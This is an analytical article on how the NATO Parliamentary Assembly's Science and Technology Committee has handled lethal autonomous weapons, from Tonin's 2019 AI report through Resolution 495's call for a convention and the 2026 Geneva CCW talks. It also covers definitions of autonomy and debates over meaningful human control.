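# Lethal autonomous weapons in the reports of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's Science and Technology Committee

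## The committee and the debate on autonomous weapons

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly (the Assembly), founded in 1955, is a consultative body of legislators from NATO member countries. It is separate from NATO itself, and its texts are recommendations. Under its rules of procedure, each country decides how to choose its delegates from its national parliament. The delegates work in five committees. One of these, the Science and Technology Committee (STC), reports on military technology and drafts resolutions on it. Its subjects include lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued about these weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules for them.

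### Reports and resolutions

The STC elects a legislator, called a rapporteur, to write each report. According to the introduction to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *2021 draft committee reports*, rapporteurs present their drafts at the spring session, where members and partner delegations comment on them. The rapporteurs then revise the drafts, and the committee adopts the final versions at the annual session in the autumn. Until it is adopted, a draft represents only the rapporteur's views.

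An adopted report represents the committee alone. A resolution carries more weight because the full NATO Parliamentary Assembly debates, amends and adopts it in plenary, usually from a committee's draft. The Assembly calls such policy recommendations formal statements of its views. A resolution opens with a preamble, which states opinions and concerns but requests no action. Requests to governments and parliaments follow in a lettered list after the word "URGES".

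Neither kind of text is binding. The Assembly sends its recommendations to governments and parliaments, and NATO's Secretary General replies to each in writing, though this appears to be a custom rather than a duty. A speaker in a Canadian parliamentary committee, in a transcript on openparliament.ca (2018), said that NATO has no real obligation to respond to the Assembly's recommendations or adopt them. Any influence the texts have probably comes through the delegates, who sit in national parliaments that vote on defence budgets and ratify treaties.

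### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of LAWS. Many of them use one close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, applies the term to weapons that select one or more targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. (The ICRC leaves out the word "lethal"; the UN talks keep it.)

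Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar emissions. The weapon compares these readings with a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user therefore cannot know in advance what or whom it will hit, or exactly when and where. This process does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition, with the weight of a footstep as its crude target profile.

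An army that wants to destroy an armoured vehicle could use one of three kinds of drone. With a remotely piloted drone, an operator watches the video feed, finds the vehicle and steers the drone all the way to impact. If the enemy jams the radio link, the attack fails. With a homing drone, the operator only has to mark the vehicle on the screen. Software then tracks the vehicle and flies the last stretch, with or without a link. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that can circle over an area until there is a target to attack. For some models, the operator sets the area and the time and loads a profile for armoured vehicles. The munition then attacks whatever matches the profile, which may be a vehicle that nobody on the operator's side has seen.

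Of these uncrewed drones, only the loitering munition is a LAWS by the ICRC's definition. The homing drone flies itself, but a person chose its target, and the ICRC expressly excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in "locking on" to a pre-defined target. It also excludes computer tools that help people decide what to attack. It counts only "certain" loitering munitions, since others need an operator's approval before they strike.

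Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person or its software finds the target, and an investigator with only the wreckage can hardly tell which did. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, cites a UN panel's report that forces in Libya in 2020 used loitering munitions that could attack without a data connection to the operator, a capability the panel called "fire, forget and find". The missing data link proves little, because a homing drone does not need one after lock-on either.

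### Human control

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in the "loop" that runs from detecting a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop the strike. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The ICRC still counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, because the strike goes ahead unless someone stops it.

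Apart from mines, most LAWS now in service have a human on the loop. The ICRC's examples include rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and active protection systems that do the same for armoured vehicles. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and militaries mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, in areas without civilians.

The value of such supervision depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. In the slides *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, Van Diggelen (2019) gave the example of a swarm of small boats approaching Dutch naval forces, which leaves operators with too little time and too much information. An operator who has two seconds to veto a shot is only nominally on the loop. C2COE (2025), a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, accordingly asks at which positions armed forces need a human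 in the loop.

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to set a standard based on the quality of the control rather than on these positions. It requires people to understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be responsible for it. How much understanding and influence that takes is disputed. The phrase is also used well beyond weapons. Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft, found a "plethora" of seemingly diverging uses.

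A research group at NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), which has no connection to the Assembly's committee, tried to clarify the concept of meaningful human control in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. The study is dated December 2025 and came out on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group found broad consensus that future battlefields need meaningful human control but, according to a summary in Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, differing views on what the concept entails in practice.

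People disagree about whether a weapon is under meaningful human control partly because control varies in several ways. The STO group distinguishes control in real time from control beforehand, control by one person from control spread over many, and direct from indirect control. The pilot of a remote drone controls it alone, directly and in real time. An autonomous loitering munition is controlled earlier and less directly, by the commander who sets its area, the engineers who build its target profile and the operator who launches it. Two people may agree on every technical fact about that munition, yet one will accept it within tight limits because they think control beforehand can be meaningful, while the other will reject it because they insist on control in real time.

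The group sees control as a property of a whole system of people, machines and organisations, rather than a feature that a weapon has or lacks, and says it needs attention from first design to last use. It lists 17 methods for securing control, including design guidelines, measures of how well operators understand a situation, and training. It also offers a "holistic bowtie model" that links the individual operator and machine to the organisation and society around them, and says that no universal solution exists. Engineers can use much of this work, but it is less helpful to legislators deciding which weapons to forbid, because the 17 methods increase control without setting a minimum level.

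### Whether to ban, regulate or rely on existing law

The argument for banning all LAWS, as summarised in Van Diggelen's slides, is that people should control individual attacks and not only the overall operation, and that only a prohibition can guarantee this. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons offers some support, because states adopted it before armies had fielded the weapons widely, and the ICRC counts such early bans among the most effective. But a ban on everything in the ICRC's definition would also prohibit the guns that protect ships from missiles, so its advocates must either accept that loss or argue for a narrower definition. They must also answer the military objection, recorded in the same slides, that some battles move too fast for human involvement.

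The ICRC favours a two-tier approach, which prohibits some LAWS and regulates the rest. It would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, for instance because machine learning changes how they work after activation. It would also prohibit weapons designed or used to target people. For all other LAWS, it would limit the targets and the duration, area and scale of use. It would allow them to operate only where no civilians are present and a human supervisor can intervene and switch them off.

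The argument for this rests on the law of armed conflict, which already requires a commander to judge whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians, whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate and whether the attackers have taken precautions. A commander who does not know which target a weapon will strike has to judge every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. That is feasible for a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but close to impossible for a munition that searches for people in a town, because a soldier may surrender or fall wounded moments before the strike. The two-tier approach also has a drawback, since the condition about civilians would keep LAWS out of most urban fighting, and armies that expect to fight in cities are unlikely to welcome it.

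Big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed binding rules in November 2026, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). A treaty would not bind them unless they joined it, so supporters of non-binding rules, such as a political declaration or a code of conduct, can argue that a voluntary text may draw some of them in. Such a text needs no ratification, and governments can revise it as the technology changes. They can also ignore it, which is why the ICRC, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, asked for binding rules that offer legal certainty and stability.

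Others see no need for a new text. The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, and it already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. The ICRC agrees with much of this and says existing law strictly constrains LAWS and rules out some types altogether. A government willing to break those rules would presumably break a new treaty as well, so effort might be better spent on compliance. The weakness in this argument is that governments interpret the existing rules differently, as the ICRC told the Secretary-General. One government may buy a weapon that another believes is illegal, even though both have promised to obey the law.

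### The talks in Geneva

States have mostly debated autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Accounts differ on when the talks began. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons* dates them to 2013, when the CCW's members decided to take up the subject. Experts first met in 2014, and after three years of informal meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017.

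In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up. The first is that the law of armed conflict applies fully to LAWS. Under others, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states must ensure accountability within a human chain of command. The principles are not binding and set no minimum level of human control, so supporters of a ban and defenders of existing law can both cite them.

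Progress was difficult because the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Before the 2021 review conference, Article 36 urged states to move directly to negotiations or to begin them independently. The conference only extended the talks. In 2023 the members gave the GGE a more specific mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal nature. From 2024 the group worked on a draft known as the rolling text, which followed the two-tier outline of prohibiting some LAWS and regulating others.

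The GGE finished in September 2026 with a report that Løvold (2026) called heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States. In *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, Travers (2026) still described what went to the November review conference as a possible basis for a future instrument.

That conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. But early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is close to the roughly 100 states that Reuters reported.

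According to Løvold, the majority then gave way step by step. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the wording of 2023. Overnight from Friday to Saturday the "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then simply an instrument. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

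On 21 November, the members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on LAWS over the next two years, leaving open whether it will be legally binding. This goes one step beyond the 2023 task, which was to develop only elements of an instrument. Every member keeps its veto. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he told AFP that the process should work out which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate. This is the two-tier approach in outline, but wording that would have committed states to it was removed from the text shortly before the end of the talks.

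ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted such rules told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officers now say that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments did this in the 1990s, when the CCW's members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel landmines and a group of states then negotiated a full ban elsewhere. The United States and Russia have never joined that treaty.

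## The 2019 and 2024 reports on artificial intelligence

Two legislators have written reports on artificial intelligence (AI) for the STC: Matej Tonin of Slovenia in 2019 and Sven Clement of Luxembourg in 2024. Both reports cover military AI in general, a much wider subject than LAWS.

The year before Tonin's report, 19 members of parliament from 15 countries went with the committee to San Diego and Silicon Valley. Their main lesson, according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Artificial intelligence central to all future defence capabilities* (2018), was that AI would be central to most future military technology. They also heard that Google had opted out of working with the US Department of Defense because of its new ethical principles for AI. Brendan McCord, head of machine learning at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told them that the Pentagon put ethics and safety first and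 that the military should be at the forefront of building norms for AI.

### Tonin's report

*Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Tonin, 2019) examines decision support and autonomous robots as military uses of AI. Decision-support software sorts information and helps a commander choose what to do. Only the robots can be lethal autonomous weapons.

The abstract lists the debate about LAWS among the "challenges" of military AI, but its two main takeaways are about other subjects. One is that the Alliance's leading innovators must invest in research on military AI to keep their position. The other is that the technology gap between Allies must stay small enough for their forces to operate together.

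Tonin set similar priorities when presenting the report in London on 13 October 2019. The German delegation summarised the discussion in Deutscher Bundestag's *65. Jahrestagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2020). Tonin called China's work on military AI worrying and concluded that Allies had to invest more and keep the gap between them from growing. Tonin added that governments had a particular responsibility to explain AI's importance to the public. Tonin turned to the legal, moral and ethical questions only after making these points, noting that defence ministries were working on them and that France planned an ethics committee for military AI. This order suggests that Tonin mainly wanted Allies to spend more and stay compatible, but it is weak evidence of how much of the report deals with LAWS, because a rapporteur with a few minutes to speak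 will naturally start with the recommendations.

Neither the abstract nor the German summary defines LAWS, assesses the Geneva talks or argues for or against a ban. Tonin came closest to a position when Fabrizio Ortis of Italy asked whether laws were needed before AI was developed. Tonin replied that development was moving ahead anyway, that no higher authority existed to decide such things, and that the world was a long way from agreed rules. Tonin said the world could probably agree only that a human should in any case control the use of AI and autonomous weapons.

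Governments that disagree about LAWS can all accept the principle, because to "control the use" of a weapon could mean controlling it in real time or only beforehand. That is probably why Tonin thought the principle could win consensus. This prediction has held up fairly well. The CCW's members endorsed human responsibility in their 2019 guiding principles, but they have still not agreed on binding rules.

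Jean-Christophe Lagarde of France doubted that even discussing general ethical rules made sense, since China, Russia and private individuals would not take ethics into account. This is a serious objection to a ban, because an Ally that gave up LAWS might have to fight an enemy that had kept them. It is a weaker objection to human control, because the law of armed conflict binds an army whatever its enemy does. An army also has its own reasons to want control, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may hit friendly troops. The German summary includes no reply from Tonin.

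The committee adopted Tonin's report unanimously. Committees sometimes reject reports, as the Economics and Security Committee did at the same session when it voted down a report on sanctions by 16 votes to 15. But the unanimous vote is weak evidence that members agreed about LAWS, because they could support more research and closer cooperation whatever they thought of a ban.

The second takeaway also bears on LAWS in a way the abstract does not mention. Allies can find it hard to fight together because their laws differ, even when their equipment is compatible. If some allies banned LAWS and others fielded them, a joint commander would have to determine which units could use which weapons, and whether troops from a country with a ban could call on an ally's autonomous munitions for support. Allies would need to agree on how much human control they require, or at least plan around their differences,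 which investment would not resolve.

### Hearings between the two reports

The committee's next discussions were mostly about how quickly armed forces could adopt new technology. In September 2020 Leona Alleslev of Canada presented a draft report on defence innovation. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation* (2020) records her argument that NATO countries were still unsurpassed in many areas of research and that the real competition was in adopting the results. The private sector now drove most progress, so governments needed to become more agile and more tolerant of risk.

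A hearing in Lisbon on 10 October 2021, the day before the plenary adopted that year's resolution from the committee, examined AI and autonomous systems that learn fast and can be difficult to understand, or to control if they go wrong. An account on the website of Nusrat Ghani, the British legislator who drafted the resolution, quotes Wendell Wallach of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs as saying, "We cannot always predict how they will act under new circumstances."

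For LAWS this is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because a commander must predict what the weapon will do to judge whether an attack is lawful. Engineers can test the weapon only in conditions they think of, and an enemy will try to create others, for instance by disguising vehicles or placing decoys. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons addresses this difficulty.

Wallach was less worried that machines would soon learn common sense, planning, high-level reasoning or moral intelligence. AI has since advanced in planning and reasoning much faster than his view suggested. The concern about prediction remains, because a system that can make more elaborate plans may also surprise its operators in more ways.

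David van Weel, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, told the same hearing that Allies were struggling to adopt new technology fast enough. He said that companies and universities now developed most of it, often for commercial purposes, and that governments had let a gap open between themselves and these developers. The visit to California had shown that part of this gap was ethical, since Google had avoided Pentagon work on principle. Closing the gap makes Wallach's problem harder to manage, at least for weapons, because faster adoption usually leaves less time for testing.

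The resolution that went to the plenary the next day dealt with arms control and would have been an obvious place to address LAWS. According to the account on Ghani's site, the resolution called for using NATO more for consultation on arms control, spending more on research and detecting the spread of biological weapons. The account mentions no request about autonomous weapons.

In 2023 Joe Weingarten of Germany wrote a report on robotics and autonomous systems for the committee. Its abstract in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's list of documents opens by describing these systems as crucial to future military capabilities and their integration into existing forces as an unresolved issue. This is again a question of adoption. For example, an army that buys autonomous vehicles has to decide which units will operate them and how they will work alongside crewed ones.

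### Clement's report

The STC discussed Clement's draft, *NATO and Artificial Intelligence: Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities*, in Sofia on 25 May 2024. At the same meeting, Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, spoke about the military lessons of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Dobroslav Dimitrov, who led a Bulgarian association of technology employers, spoke about AI, the battlefields of the future and, in the programme's words, a "human paradox".

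The Canadian delegation, reporting as the Association parlementaire canadienne de l'OTAN, recorded that one of its members, Rachel Blaney, raised good practice in procurement during the discussion of Clement's draft. Procurement is one way a government can impose human control without waiting for a treaty. It can refuse to buy a weapon unless an operator can stop a strike, or require the manufacturer to show how the weapon behaves when its sensors are jammed. The delegation did not detail the practices Blaney had in mind, and it recorded only Canada's contributions, so other members' views of the draft cannot be determined from its account.

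The abstract of Clement's 2024 report, as listed by the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, opens with the expectation that AI will rapidly change how people live, work and fight. It cites experts who believe that AI could revolutionise warfare. Tonin's 2019 report began similarly, with the view of "almost all defence experts" that AI could affect every sphere of warfare. The opening lines of Clement's abstract mention neither LAWS nor human control, so they do not show whether Clement went further than Tonin on either.

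The clearest change between 2019 and 2024 is that the Assembly as a whole took a position, whereas Tonin's report represented only the committee. At the Assembly's November 2024 session in Montréal, the STC also put forward a resolution on military AI, which the plenary adopted. *Assemblée parlementaire de l'OTAN* (Francken, 2024), the Belgian delegation's report on the session, lists it among five resolutions addressed to the governments of NATO countries. The resolution's title refers to the "responsible use" of AI, a condition that neither of Tonin's takeaways contained.

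Some of the same people remained involved. Clement, for example, asked about NATO's cooperation with the EU's defence agency at the London meeting in 2019, according to the German delegation's record, and became acting rapporteur for the committee's report on uncrewed warfare in 2025.

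## Resolution 495 and the call for an international convention

The STC took Resolution 495, *Harnessing Opportunities of the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, to Montréal, where the plenary adopted it on 25 November 2024. The full text is in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024* (2024). Only one sentence concerns LAWS. In paragraph 3 of the preamble, the Assembly reaffirms "the need to adopt an international convention" on the use of AI in these weapons.

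A convention is a treaty, so the Assembly endorsed more than a political declaration or a code of conduct. This puts it closer to the states that want binding rules than to those that oppose them. But the sentence does not specify what the treaty would contain, and the Assembly did not ask any government to negotiate one.

### The wording of paragraph 3

The convention would be one "governing the use" of AI in LAWS. This wording suggests regulation, since legislators who wanted a complete ban would more naturally have written "prohibiting", but it still allows for prohibitions. The CCW governs blinding laser weapons by banning them and landmines by restricting them, and a treaty on the two-tier model would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Supporters of a broad ban and supporters of light rules could therefore both have voted for paragraph 3.

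The word "use" may also matter, because a treaty that covered only use would still let an army develop, build and stockpile LAWS. In 2014, members of the European Parliament voted by 534 to 49 for a much broader ban, on the "development, production and use" of fully autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*.

Some LAWS contain no AI, so a treaty on "AI in" LAWS might not cover them all, and governments could argue for years about which software counts as AI. The drafters probably did not intend this gap. They were writing a resolution about AI, the part of the weapon that concerned them.

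In Resolution 495, the Assembly affirms human control only once, in paragraph 12, and only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The same wording would require little if applied to LAWS, because a commander who switches on a loitering munition has decided to use it. The resolution sets no standard for what people must know before deciding to use a weapon or what they must still be able to change afterward. It also does not define LAWS or mention the CCW.

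### The ten requests

None of the ten requests to governments and parliaments mentions LAWS or a convention. Most are about adopting AI faster and more consistently. The Assembly wants NATO to keep its technological edge, Allied systems to work together and every Ally to reach a minimum level of AI adaptation. Request (h) is about ethical oversight when armed forces adopt civilian technology.

Requests (g) and (j) come closest to arms control. In (g), the Assembly asks governments to build on existing approaches to regulating military AI, while balancing military considerations and political priorities. In (j), it asks them to keep supporting "inclusive and universal norms and standards" on how armed forces use AI. Either a treaty or a voluntary declaration could create such norms, so a government could do everything the Assembly requested and still vote against a treaty in Geneva.

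The committee has made firmer requests on other weapons. *Reviving Arms Control in a Dynamic Strategic Environment* (2021), a NATO Parliamentary Assembly resolution that the committee presented, asked governments to explore adopting a protocol for checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty. On emerging technologies, which include AI and autonomy, it asked them only to explore "preliminary rules-of-the-road, standards, and norms". By 2024 the Assembly had moved from exploring norms to affirming the need for a treaty, but its requests had hardly changed.

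The adopted text does not explain why the call stayed in the preamble. Paragraph 3 comes between a paragraph on how AI will revolutionise warfare and one on the challenges it may bring, and the resolution does not return to the subject. This isolated mention could reflect a late amendment, or a compromise between delegations that wanted a treaty and others that did not want to press their governments for one, but this is conjecture.

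### The missing earlier call

"Reaffirming" implies that the Assembly had called for a convention before, but there is no such call in the declaration and nine resolutions of 2018, collected in NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2019), the six resolutions of 2019, collected in NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2020), or the 2021 resolution on arms control. The closest passage from 2018 encourages NATO's scientists to do more work on autonomy and AI. The committee's 2019 resolution was about cyber security, and the norms it supported were for cyberspace. An earlier call could still exist in the Assembly's other texts, such as those of 2020, 2022 and 2023.

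The Assembly may also be using the word loosely. In paragraph 6 of Resolution 495, it "reaffirms" NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which Allied governments endorsed in 2021, so there it is clearly supporting someone else's text. Paragraph 3 could be doing the same, but NATO's published policy on autonomous systems contains no call for a treaty that the Assembly could have been supporting. Unless an earlier text is found, paragraph 3 is better evidence of the Assembly's view in 2024 than of a long-standing policy.

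### NATO's own policy

The six Principles of Responsible Use are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's autonomy plan applies all six to autonomous systems that use AI, and gives NATO's Data and AI Review Board a role in implementing them.

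On LAWS, NATO undertakes to align with the guiding principles that the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. The plan highlights two of them, one on the law of armed conflict and one that describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for dealing with LAWS. It does not repeat the principle of human responsibility, though NATO's own principle of responsibility and accountability is similar.

NATO presents this work as a complement to "guidelines agreed or to be agreed in the CCW". The word "guidelines" suggests that the planners expected further voluntary texts from the CCW. The plan does not rule out a treaty, and each government, rather than NATO, would decide whether to join one. But the plan gives no sign that legislators from the same countries saw a need for a convention.

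The Assembly welcomes NATO's revised AI strategy in paragraph 6, but the strategy's public version does not mention LAWS. In it, NATO aims to contribute more to "shaping norms and standards" for the responsible military use of AI, and request (j) uses almost the same language. The requests in Resolution 495 thus stay within NATO policy, but paragraph 3 goes beyond it.

NATO's approach has the practical advantage that engineers can apply a principle such as governability while they are still designing a weapon, whereas a treaty may take years to negotiate and ratify. But the principles do not bind Russia or China, and the Allies can reinterpret them among themselves if the principles become inconvenient during a war. They also set no minimum level of human control that an outsider could check.

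### Allied governments

The governments addressed by Resolution 495 disagree about a treaty. In *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (N° 2748)*, a report for the European affairs committee of France's National Assembly, Pribetich (2026) lists Belgium, France, Germany and Spain among the countries that have supported a legally binding instrument. The United States opposed binding rules at the Geneva conference in November 2026, according to Reuters.

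Less demanding steps have wide support at the UN General Assembly. In November 2023, 164 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution on the "urgent need" for international action, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023). On 6 November 2025, the same committee called on the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

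At most 13 of NATO's 32 members voted against the 2025 resolution or abstained, so most either supported it or missed the vote. The totals do not show how individual Allies voted. A vote in favour did not commit a government to a treaty, since the resolution asked the CCW's members to finish preparatory work and left negotiations for later. The drop from 164 to 156 votes in favour is too small to mean much, because the two resolutions differed and some delegations miss any given vote.

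A government that supports a treaty may not intend to give up many weapons. Pribetich explains that France distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons from lethal weapons that "integrate" autonomy. It rejects weapons that can change the limits on their own use or attack without human approval, but accepts those that work within a strictly defined framework, in situations planned in advance, as long as a person makes the final decision to attack.

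Pribetich finds this distinction too formal and easy to evade. States could build weapons just short of the legal limit and keep the ability to make them more autonomous quickly, and he expects they would use that ability in a war. He compares such states to countries that stay just below a nuclear threshold, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. Any convention would face this problem, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may need only a software change to attack without it, and peacetime inspectors would have found the weapon lawful.

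### Other parliaments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own assembly of national legislators. On 27 January 2023 they adopted a far more specific text than Resolution 495. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2023) supports a two-part proposal that a group of European states had made in Geneva:

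- States would recognise that existing law already bans LAWS that nobody can use lawfully, including any that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.
- They would agree on rules for other weapons with elements of autonomy. These rules would ensure appropriate human control from design to use, keep people responsible and reduce the risks of malfunction.

The case for human control in this text starts from proportionality. Whether an attack would cause too much harm to civilians depends on values and on the situation, so the legislators concluded that a formula cannot settle it and that "at least a minimum degree of human control is indispensable". They allowed for control at three stages. Engineers can exercise it when they design the weapon, and commanders when they activate it, provided that they understand both the weapon and the surroundings. Control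 during the attack itself "may be thought necessary". This wording would let states accept prior control for some weapons and require real-time control for others.

The resolution's goal is a binding text, either a protocol to the CCW or a separate convention, with a code of conduct until states are ready for one. The draft in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023) called the binding text a "long-term goal", but the adopted version dropped "long-term". If the talks fail to produce consensus within a reasonable time, states should consider starting work at the Council of Europe instead.

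The Council of Europe text, like Resolution 495, is a recommendation, but it calls directly on governments to support the two-part approach. A national legislator can compare a minister's position with that approach point by point. With paragraph 3 of Resolution 495, the legislator can check only whether the minister supports a convention at all.

The European Parliament has gone furthest towards prohibition. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) reports that on 12 September 2018, 82% of the members voting supported a resolution for an international ban on LAWS. Pribetich describes the resolution more narrowly, as a call for a binding instrument against LAWS that are not under meaningful human control. A ban on those terms would not cover a ship's supervised missile defences if the supervision counted as meaningful, so it would be closer to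 the two-tier approach than the word "ban" suggests. The Parliament reaffirmed its position in January 2021.

Pribetich's own report, dated 17 June 2026, accompanied a proposal for the National Assembly to support a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. He wanted France and the EU to take a common position before the CCW's review conference and suggested a meeting of states that favoured negotiations. He also wanted the treaty to be based on human control instead of a technical definition of autonomy, which had held up the talks and could be evaded by states. The control would have to be real rather than formal, and rest with identifiable people instead of being spread along a chain of decisions. States would then argue about the meaning of "real" instead of the definition of autonomy, but that argument may be more useful because it is about what operators know and can do.

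### Whether rivals would comply

The preamble of Resolution 495 also contains a partial argument against the treaty. In paragraph 10 the Assembly warns that China and Russia are using AI to strengthen their armed forces with "fewer democratic and ethical constraints than Allies". In paragraph 11 it adds that they may not abide by international initiatives on responsible military AI. As evidence, it notes that China attended a summit on the subject in Seoul but did not endorse the resulting Blueprint for Action.

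Opponents of a treaty can therefore argue that Allies would give up LAWS while their enemies kept them, an objection Lagarde's remark raised in 2019. Pribetich, who supports a treaty, accepts that governments fear such a disadvantage and thinks this fear partly explains the deadlock in Geneva.

A rival could refuse to join the treaty, or it could join and cheat. China's decision not to endorse the text in Seoul is evidence only that it might refuse, since it broke no promise by declining. The Assembly's 2021 resolution on arms control contains better evidence of cheating, at least by Russia. The resolution lists Russian violations of four agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Violations of a treaty on LAWS would be harder to prove, because they might involve only a software change.

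Supporters reply that a treaty can influence countries that stay outside it. Pribetich argues that once enough states have joined, arms manufacturers, military planners and diplomats begin to adapt, even in countries that have not signed. This seems plausible for companies that sell to many governments and would rather build one version of a weapon that all of them can buy. It is less convincing for a country at war that makes its own drones. Pribetich himself reports a warning from Pierre Fossier, scientific director of the French arms company Thales, that crude LAWS take few resources to make, which means commercial pressure would not affect some producers.

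His other reply is that having no rules is also risky. If each army expects the others to add autonomy, each has a reason to add more, and all may end up with weapons their commanders control less well. Pribetich cites the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions as examples of how common limits can weaken this incentive. The argument works best if the main military powers take part. Without them, a treaty would restrain its members while the rivals they worry about most kept adding autonomy.

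How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the treaty would prohibit. Under the first part of the Council of Europe proposal, Allies would give up only weapons they could not lawfully use anyway, so a rival's refusal to join would put them at little disadvantage. A ban on all LAWS would put them at a much greater disadvantage, because they might lose defences they would need against an enemy's autonomous drones. Under the second part of the proposal, the disadvantage would be somewhere between these two, depending on how strictly states defined appropriate control.

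The Assembly has continued to support arms control despite Russian violations. In 2019 it supported the United States' withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Russia had broken, but it also backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2021 it called for pressure on Russia to keep its commitments and for direct talks with China about joining "mutual, comprehensive, and verifiable" arms control. A LAWS convention could follow this pattern if it let members withdraw when a rival's violations threatened them, although they would first have to detect the violations.

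Paragraph 3 is compatible with negotiating a convention either in the CCW or elsewhere, but request (j) makes the choice harder because the Assembly wants norms that are "universal". Russia can block any text in the CCW, so a convention negotiated there would probably have to be weak enough for Russia to accept. States could write a stronger one elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but it would begin without Russia and quite possibly without the United States.

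## The 2025 report on uncrewed warfare and Resolution 503

On 12 October 2025, at the Assembly's session in Ljubljana, the STC adopted Clement's report *Mastering the Future of Uncrewed Warfare* and a draft resolution. Both votes were unanimous, according to the German Bundestag's *71. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2026). The plenary adopted the draft the next day as Resolution 503, *Preparing NATO for the Future of Uncrewed Warfare*.

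Uncrewed systems include autonomous weapons as well as remotely piloted ones, so both the report and Resolution 503 could have covered LAWS. The resolution does not mention LAWS, the CCW or human control over weapons, and it does not repeat the call for a convention that the Assembly had made less than a year earlier.

### Clement's report

Clement cited Russian violations of NATO airspace and Ukraine's inventive use of drones as evidence that the subject was urgent, according to the Dutch delegation's record, Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van de jaarvergadering 2025 te Ljubljana* (2026). According to the German record, the report also drew on conflicts in Africa and South Asia.

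In a NATO Parliamentary Assembly news release, Clement said that uncrewed systems let forces without advanced equipment "inflict damage on conventionally more superior opponents". This has helped Ukraine against a larger army, but NATO has more to lose from cheap drones because it would be the better-equipped side in most wars it might fight.

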